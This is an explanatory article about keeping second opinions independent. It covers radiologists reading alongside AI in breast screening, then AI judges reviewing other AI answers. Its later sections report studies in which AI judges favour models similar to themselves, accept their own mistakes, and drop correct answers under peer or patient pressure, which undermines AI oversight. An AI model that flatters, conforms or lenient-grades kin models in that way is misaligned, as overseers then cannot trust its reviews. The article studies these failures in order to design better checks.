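More false alarms from the AI don't seem to explain this, since 22% of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled after a radiologist flagged them. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also reported that cancer was more common among recalled women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist. The radiologists seem to have wanted stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague. These figures don't prove it, because the AI may have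 flagged a different mix of obvious and doubtful findings.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had already seen nothing suspicious nudged the radiologists towards "no recall". If so, this is the familiar anchoring on a human opinion, and it counted against the AI's finding. The effect might be weaker in a service where only one colleague had read the images and found nothing suspicious. The trial didn't run that arrangement, but reconstructed it from the three readings.

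The British GEMINI study added AI to ordinary reading, and the AI flagged 1,345 women for an additional human review (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). The reviewers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 women, a third fewer, and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers. A service should weigh the fewer reviews against the one missed cancer before it buys extra arbitration time.

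### When the radiologist can see the AI's output

The strongest evidence for showing AI output to radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading.

The software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings on the mammograms to help the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the marks influenced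 what they saw on it.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference in sensitivity. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026. If we ignore consensus meetings, a 44% cut means that only about 12% of women had a second reader.

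These sensitivities can't be compared with the 48% and 49% from London, because the London count included cancers found at the next screen. The AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. If interval cancers hadn't fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra cancers found at screening.

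According to the position paper, the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But those features don't rule out overdiagnosis, just as they don't for the extra cancers that human second readers find. A better sign of benefit is that the AI arm had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, a finding epocrates also reports. Results from the next screening round would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

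### What MASAI means for blinding

MASAI is good evidence against a rule that radiologists must never see an AI's output before they decide. Readers who could see it found more cancers, with no loss of specificity and far less work. The result also fits the calculation for pathologists, in which anchoring on a more accurate colleague helps. If the software marks cancers that a radiologist overlooks, some anchoring on its marks is useful.

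But MASAI doesn't show that visible output is better than hidden output, because no group of women had AI readings that the radiologists couldn't see. The trial also changed several parts of the workflow at once. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the marks directed them to the right place. They may have searched harder when the score was 10, since readers find rare cancers more easily when they have reason to expect them. Or they may have had more time for each difficult case because the easy ones needed only one reader.

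A service would use AI differently depending on whether the marks or the score produced most of the benefit. If the marks did, the service could add them to ordinary double reading and perhaps find even more cancers. If the score did, the service could use it to allocate readers' time and hide the marks until each radiologist had decided. MASAI supports using the whole package, but it doesn't show which part could safely be dropped.

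The arrangement is most likely to miss a cancer when the software gives it a low score. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. The other 12.9% of screen-detected cancers would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule, and a radiologist who knew the score was low would have had less reason to look hard. A newer version reduces this risk but does not remove it, since it gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but to no larger a share of interval cancers.

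Radiologists in Germany have also used visible AI output in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. It grouped examinations by whether a radiologist had used the AI-supported viewer instead of randomizing them, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI about the effect of the AI itself.

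### When the AI is wrong

The AI's marks are useful only if radiologists can still reject the wrong ones. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists BI-RADS grades that supposedly came from an AI, some of them wrong. Even experienced radiologists graded the mammograms less accurately when the suggested grade was wrong.

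A more recent experiment found something close to the opposite. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists a first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The marks came from either AI or one of five other radiologists, and looked the same on screen. The researchers randomised which kind of marks each second reader saw and whether the second reader learned their source.

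For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mostly because second readers removed its false alarms. Second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first and in 13.6% when they didn't.

Second readers were also too ready to dismiss the AI's correct marks. They rejected 13 of them, but never rejected a correct mark from a colleague. Without those 13 dismissals, sensitivity with AI as the first reader would have been about 92% rather than 85.2%, slightly above the 90.7% when a radiologist read first.

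Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the second reader didn't know that the marks came from AI, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. The cancers were mostly small or faint. The AI had also raised more false alarms than the radiologists (its specificity was 71.5%, and their average was 84.5%), so its correct marks often appeared alongside incorrect ones. The second readers had seen the AI's error rates beforehand and had no earlier mammograms to consult.

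The second readers also caught some kinds of false alarm better than others, removing 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist can trust an AI too little on one kind of finding and too much on another. The experiment had no group that read without marks, so it can't show how much the marks influenced the readers.

Given these results, it is unsafe to predict how readers will react to AI from studies of how they react to human colleagues, such as the dermatopathology trial. A department that introduces AI for reading slides would have to measure again how a second opinion affects its readers, using wrong AI diagnoses as well as right ones.

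### During the reading or after it

A service that wants its radiologists to use AI output has to decide when to show it to them. If the AI's marks appear from the start, they can guide the search and perhaps save time, but radiologists may pay less attention to an unmarked breast. If the marks appear only after radiologists have recorded a decision, they search the whole image first and then use the AI as a check. This takes longer because some images need a second look.

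Neither MASAI nor ScreenTrustCAD compared showing the AI's output before the human decision with showing it afterwards. Gommers's thesis has a chapter on automation bias and the timing of AI support. Until a trial compares the two timings, the safer choice depends on what the AI is for. A service that uses AI to replace a reader should hide its output until the human decision is recorded, because otherwise the two readings are no longer separate. A service that keeps two human readers can experiment with showing it earlier.

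Showing both human readers the same AI marks can also lead them to the same mistake, even if they can't copy each other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 reader study, used this setup in its sessions with AI. The second radiologist was blinded to the first, but both could see the AI's scores and marks.

Suppose the AI leaves 10 cancers out of 100 unmarked. Without AI, each radiologist would find six of the ten, and if their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same one or two. If the lack of a mark made each radiologist less thorough, and each found only four, both would miss the same three or four, even though neither saw the other's decision. Hiding the AI's output from one radiologist would prevent some of these extra misses, and the other could still use the marks.

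Some programmes already reveal the AI's output in stages. In the prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Any case with an AI score of 10 then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see what the software had found. This keeps the human readings independent, but radiologists at the meeting then face the same difficulty as in Stockholm: they have to judge cases that only the AI has flagged.

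### Setting the threshold, and the EDITH trial

Every arrangement depends on how suspicious a finding must be before the AI flags it, and a threshold set on older images may not suit newer ones. Kelly and colleagues tested the software at two London services without letting its decisions affect care. Using a threshold set on images from 2016, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other on images from 2023, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

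Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older records, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. A service should therefore first test the software on images from its own machines without acting on the results, and test it again after any upgrade. If the London services had gone live with the first threshold, their arbitrators would have faced many false alarms and might have learned to dismiss the AI altogether.

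The records system also needs changes. At the time of Kelly's study, the national screening software could not import AI results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not supply. If the AI gave a reason, such as "new mass" or "cluster of calcifications", arbitrators would also have something to judge besides a box on the image.

A large British trial called EDITH should provide better evidence on several of these points. In March 2026, Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, described it in O'Hare's article as a prospective comparison of different AI tools across 30 sites. She expected the London arbitration results to help the trial's researchers decide what to do when a human reader judges a woman's mammogram normal and the AI does not.

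Any service with a similar problem could test one solution itself. Its software would show arbitrators the suspicious area in the same kind of box whether a person or the AI had marked it, as Sossavi and colleagues did, and would reveal the source in a random half of cases. It would also hide the fact that a colleague had passed the woman. If arbitrators recalled more of the women with cancer when the source was hidden, without recalling many more women without cancer, the service would have good reason to keep it hidden.

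## How to set up an AI that reviews another AI's answer

Someone who doesn't want to depend on one AI's answer can put the same question to a second AI. But if the second AI has read the first answer, it may agree only because that answer influenced it. The obvious way to get a second opinion, which is to paste the first answer into another chatbot and ask whether it is right, carries this risk. So does company software that passes one model's output to another with an earlier score or label attached.

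### How an earlier score affects an AI judge

Many companies use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to score what other models write. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing such a model an earlier score changes the score it gives. Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable. The texts were all of moderate to good quality, with five each for summarising, reviewing code, creative writing and answering factual questions.

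In the first condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but the researchers had drawn it at random from 0 to 3.99. They made 192,000 runs in all. The table compares the third condition with the first.

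| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

When shown an earlier score, seven of the eight judges (all except Llama-3.1-8B) gave lower scores by more than chance would explain. Scores fell by about 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 points for the other kinds of text. The earlier scores were all low, so the study didn't test whether a high one would make a judge more lenient. The attempt number, which always appeared with the earlier score, may have caused some of the drop.

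Someone who asks for a second judgement wants one that doesn't depend on the first, and here the first was a random number. Still, a judge that treated the earlier score as real might reasonably have given it some weight.

Neither remedy the researchers tried worked reliably. When they tested GPT-4.1 on a single summary, the score fell by 0.43 points with no remedy. Asking the model to reason step by step made the fall larger (0.63), and telling it to disregard earlier scores left the fall about the same (0.46). The instruction to disregard earlier scores worked better in a second experiment, described next, but Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend any prompt as a general solution. The direct remedy is to leave the earlier score out.

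The second experiment used 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns against content rules. People had established the right label for each sample, and an older model, Llama-3-8B, had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these mistakes when the wrong label was hidden but only 25 when it was shown.

In the same data, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as Llama on 146 of the 222 samples when it couldn't see Llama's label, and on 181 when it could. Anchoring therefore accounts for about 35 of the 181 repeated mistakes. The other 146 are shared errors that would have happened anyway, even though the two models come from different companies.

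Kapetanovic and colleagues also took the 219 samples that Llama had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether the wrong label was hidden or shown. On Llama's real mistakes, the warning reduced the harm from showing the label but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of those mistakes with the label hidden and 22.5% with it shown.

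### Changing an answer after seeing someone else's

A second AI that has already answered can still abandon its answer when it sees other answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented peers and asked again. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

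Part of this difference probably arises because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder. The peers also gave answers without reasons, and reasons might have helped a mistaken model more. Results also varied widely by model. When six peers gave wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4%.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a study of debates between models, found that a model was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model shared it. In a pair, a second AI that disagrees with the first always lacks that support, although one other AI exerts less pressure than six peers who all agree.

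The apparent source of an answer also affects how much it sways a model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 6.9% when they were labeled as a different family of models, and 16.4% when they were labeled as the model's own family, though the increase from 13.3% to 16.4% could be due to chance. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of seven models on 1,035 medical cases, the same wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy more when it was attributed to a clinician than to a lay person.

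A reviewer told that the first answer came from a rival company's model may discount right answers as well as wrong ones. Soffer and colleagues tested only cases where the majority was wrong, so their results don't show that a reviewer should always be told this. Leaving out the name avoids the problem.

Step-by-step reasoning halved the adoption of wrong answers in Soffer's experiment, to 6.7%, but according to Kapetanovic's summary it made anchoring worse. Anyone relying on it would need to test it on their own model and task.

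Most of these models are small or no longer current, but newer ones can also be swayed by a wrong opinion. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had a simulated patient press a wrong diagnosis on models over three turns. On average, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most resistant. Yet when the patient's diagnosis was close to the correct one, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. A wrong opinion can evidently change a model's diagnosis without the model copying it, so counting only copied answers would understate the influence. These rates may not apply to an AI reviewer, because repeated pressure from a patient is stronger than a single look at another AI's answer.

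### Why hiding the first answer is not enough

Hiding the first answer can't prevent shared errors, and this risk is greatest when both answers come from the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small models questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers had it solve the question again in a new session without the first answer. In 79.0% of these cases, it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it.

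Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each mistake was.

Different models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, with questions that had more options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

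Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Someone who chooses the two best models may therefore get a pair that fails on the same questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are after adjusting for their accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Its measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement as how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they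 actually agree on 83% of questions, CAPA is (0.83 − 0.653) ÷ 0.347, or about 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An AI judge is unlikely to mark an answer wrong if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

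Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work that puts typical correlations between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

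Some evidence suggests instead that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three newer models could check whether pieces of work met set requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether these overlaps are low depends on how often the models err. Suppose overlap means the number of items both models got wrong, divided by the number at least one got wrong. If each model erred on 30% of items, independent errors would overlap by about 18%, so the reported figures would suggest little shared error. If each erred on 10%, independent errors would overlap by only about 5%, and an overlap of 20% would suggest substantial shared error.

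Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses was about 0.3, lower than the 0.5 estimated for English mammogram readers.

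The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. Song also reports problems with some of the records, and an automatic program decided which errors a review had found, with nobody checking it by hand. The result still favours using a capable model from another company over asking the same one twice, but cheaper models were no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

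### Answering and criticising are different jobs

A second AI can answer the question independently, which requires blinding it to the answer the person already has. To criticise that answer instead, the AI has to see it.

An independent answer shows whether another model reaches the same conclusion, but not whether the first answer reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, cited a nonexistent source, or left out a warning. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, similarly notes that a good second opinion may also identify missing information, change the order in which doctors consider possible diagnoses, or point out an underestimated risk.

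A critic that starts from the first answer can easily accept it. Critics are also bad at noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models checking flawed reasoning had the most trouble with missing premises, as did human readers. An independent answer should help, because anything in it that the first answer lacks is a possible omission.

Jin and colleagues compared several ways for a model to check its own answers about medical images. The table gives averages over six models and five sets of questions. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

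| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer and judge it | 73% | 84% |
| Solve the question again with the answer hidden, then compare | 90% | 95% |
| Describe the image with the answer hidden, then judge the answer | 59% | 74% |
| Test one specific difference between two possible answers | 40% | 62% |

A useful check accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones. Having the same model solve the question again was the worst method by this standard, with a difference of only five percentage points, because the model mostly repeated its first answer. Hiding the first answer from the same model is therefore no substitute for using a different model.

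In the third method, which is the closest to a staged review, the model records its observations before it reads the answer. This widened the gap to about 16 points.

The last method, which Jin and colleagues call MirageCheck, had the widest gap, at about 22 points. Suppose the first answer is "fluid around the left lung". The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, this time with "fluid around the right lung". It then turns the difference into a neutral question, "Which side is the fluid on?" A new session receives only the image and that question, and records an observation. Finally, the model decides which answer the observation supports. The method still rejected 38% of right answers, so whoever checks the rejections has plenty of work.

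### The answer-then-disclose sequence

A reviewer can do both jobs in order, as in the staged review for pathologists.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Answer | The second AI receives the original question and all the evidence, but not the first answer. |
| 2. Record | The software saves the second AI's answer, reasons and level of confidence, and nobody can edit them afterwards. |
| 3. Disclose | The second AI receives the first answer, without the name of the model that wrote it. |
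| 4. Criticise | It lists specific errors and omissions, states whether it has changed its own answer, and cites the evidence for any change. |
| 5. Show | The person sees the first answer, the second AI's answer before and after disclosure, and the criticism. |

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice she has to give. The first AI answers one month. The second AI, which has only the lease and the question, answers two months and cites clause 14. After reading the first AI's answer, it changes its own to one month without citing a clause. If the tenant saw only this final answer, she would think the two AIs agreed. Because she can also see the second AI's original answer, she knows to read clause 14 herself.

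The wording of a question can reveal the first AI's answer. "How much notice do I have to give?" is more neutral than "Is one month's notice enough?", which suggests an answer. It is safest to reuse the wording given to the first AI. A person using two chatbots should also start a new conversation, turn off any memory of earlier ones, and save the second answer before pasting in the first.

It may matter whether the second AI can see its own recorded answer at step 4. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had chosen the other option. The model changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 85.0% when it could not.

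The model should have followed some of the advice, so neither rate is right in itself. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident the model should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the other model's stated accuracy. After opposing advice, its confidence was 0.30 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 when its first answer was hidden, and 0.09 too high when that answer was visible. This favours keeping the recorded answer visible. But seeing its own answer also made the model more confident when it had received no advice, so it may keep some wrong answers.

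If the first AI's work is too long to do twice, such as a 40-page report or a large program, the person can choose the few facts or calculations that matter most and ask the second AI about each one separately, without showing it the first AI's answer. The second AI can then criticise the whole document. Most of the document gets only this unblinded check, so the choice of questions matters.

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. Jin's results support recording observations before disclosure, and Kumaran's support keeping the recorded answer visible, but both studies used narrow questions with known answers. No one has tested whether people make better decisions when they see both stages.

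### An invented example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the first AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A blinded second AI gives a different answer to 75 of the 100 and the same wrong answer to the other 25. It also disagrees on 90 of the 900 questions the first AI got right, and these are false alarms. A human expert, the resolver, spends ten minutes on each disagreement and always finds the right answer.

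Suppose the second AI sees the first AI's answers and adopts a fifth of those it would otherwise have disagreed with. It then flags 60 of the first AI's errors instead of 75, and raises 72 false alarms instead of 90.

| | Blinded | Unblinded, adopts a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 75 | 60 |
| Errors not flagged | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 72 |
| Resolver's time | 27.5 hours | 22 hours |
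| Resolver's time per error found | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Questions on which the AIs agree | 835 | 868 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Blinded review takes 5.5 hours longer than unblinded review and finds 15 more errors, which is 22 minutes per additional error. The extra time is worthwhile if missing one wrong answer does more harm than losing 22 minutes of an expert's time. That is probably true for a question about medication, but may not be for one about restaurants.

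The last two rows matter most to someone who only wants to know whether two AIs agree. When the second AI can see the first one's answer, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable.

These times change if the second AI is better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. If it adopts two fifths of the right answers it would have disputed and a fifth of the wrong ones, false alarms fall to 54 and the resolver needs 19 hours. Blinding then adds 34 minutes for each extra error found. Qu's small models, however, gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. If the second AI adopts only a tenth of the right answers, there are 81 false alarms, and blinding adds 16 minutes for each extra error found.

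A fifth is a plausible rate of adoption, but real rates vary widely. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the labels that Llama had got wrong, the number it disagreed with fell from 76 to 41 (46%). With the randomly chosen wrong labels, it fell from 194 to 178 (8%). The samples also differed, but a model is probably more likely to adopt another model's real mistake than a random one. Experiments that use random wrong answers may therefore underestimate how much one AI copies another.

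Using the same model for both readings could do more harm than showing a different model the first answer. At the rates Jin and colleagues measured for solving a question again, the second reading would flag only about 10 of the 100 errors and raise about 47 false alarms. Of the answers on which the two readings agreed, 9.5% would still be wrong, barely below the 10% error rate before review. Jin's models were small and the questions were hard for them, so a stronger model might do better.

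The staged sequence lets the resolver choose which disagreements to check, because all 165 are on record after step 2, before disclosure leads the second AI to withdraw 33 of them. Under equal adoption, the second AI withdraws real errors and false alarms at the same rate. Real errors then make up 15 of the 33 withdrawn disagreements (45%), the same proportion as among the 132 it keeps, so a withdrawal is no reason to skip a case. If the second AI withdrew false alarms more readily than real errors, a busy resolver could start with the disagreements it kept. An organisation can find out which is true by checking a batch of withdrawn and kept disagreements.

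The resolver will also make mistakes. Suppose the second AI's answer is right in all 75 cases where it disputes an error, and the resolver picks the wrong answer in one disagreement out of five. Blinded review then corrects 60 errors and replaces 18 right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 42. Unblinded review corrects 48 errors and replaces about 14 right answers, a net gain of about 34. If the resolver is another AI, it may make the same mistake it is supposed to judge, so the rule for settling disagreements needs to be tested separately.

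### What transfers from medicine

The distinction between anchoring and shared error also applies to AI reviewers, as GPT-4.1's 35 and 146 repeated labels show. The formula from pathology for how anchoring changes a reviewer's accuracy applies too. A weak second AI may give better final answers if it copies a strong first one, but then it is no use as a check on the first.

Testing for anchoring is much easier with AI than with human readers. The test doesn't need a washout period like the 12 months in the dermatopathology trial, because a new AI session has no memory of the last one unless the software provides it. An organisation can run the same question twice on the same day, once with the first answer hidden and once with it shown.

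Testing the reviewer on each case both with and without disclosure also reduces the number of cases needed. Kapetanovic and colleagues needed only 219 samples to detect the fall in accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, because GPT-4.1 labelled each sample both ways. A study that randomised disclosure between separate cases would need about 520 in each group, according to the formula for auditing human readers.

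A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so if the second AI changes its answer after seeing the first AI's, the first answer isn't always the cause. In Song's study, two separate Claude reviews of the same material shared only about half of their findings. The organisation should therefore test each question several times with the first answer hidden, to measure how often the second AI changes its answer anyway. The dermatopathology trial used its control cases for the same purpose. The organisation also has to repeat the test when a company updates its model, just as a screening service has to retest its AI on a new mammography machine.

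The medical figures themselves don't apply to AI reviewers. Mammogram readers miss cancers that are faint or hidden by other tissue, whereas language models may share a mistake because they learned from the same texts. The correlation between two chatbots could be higher or lower than the 0.5 between English readers. There is also no reason to expect AIs to copy in the same direction as English second readers.

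A more capable AI reviewer should find more errors, as the best Dutch second readers did, but it may also make more of the same mistakes as the first AI. The only safe way to choose a reviewer is to test several models on questions the first AI is known to have answered wrongly, and count how many of those errors each model catches with the first answer hidden.
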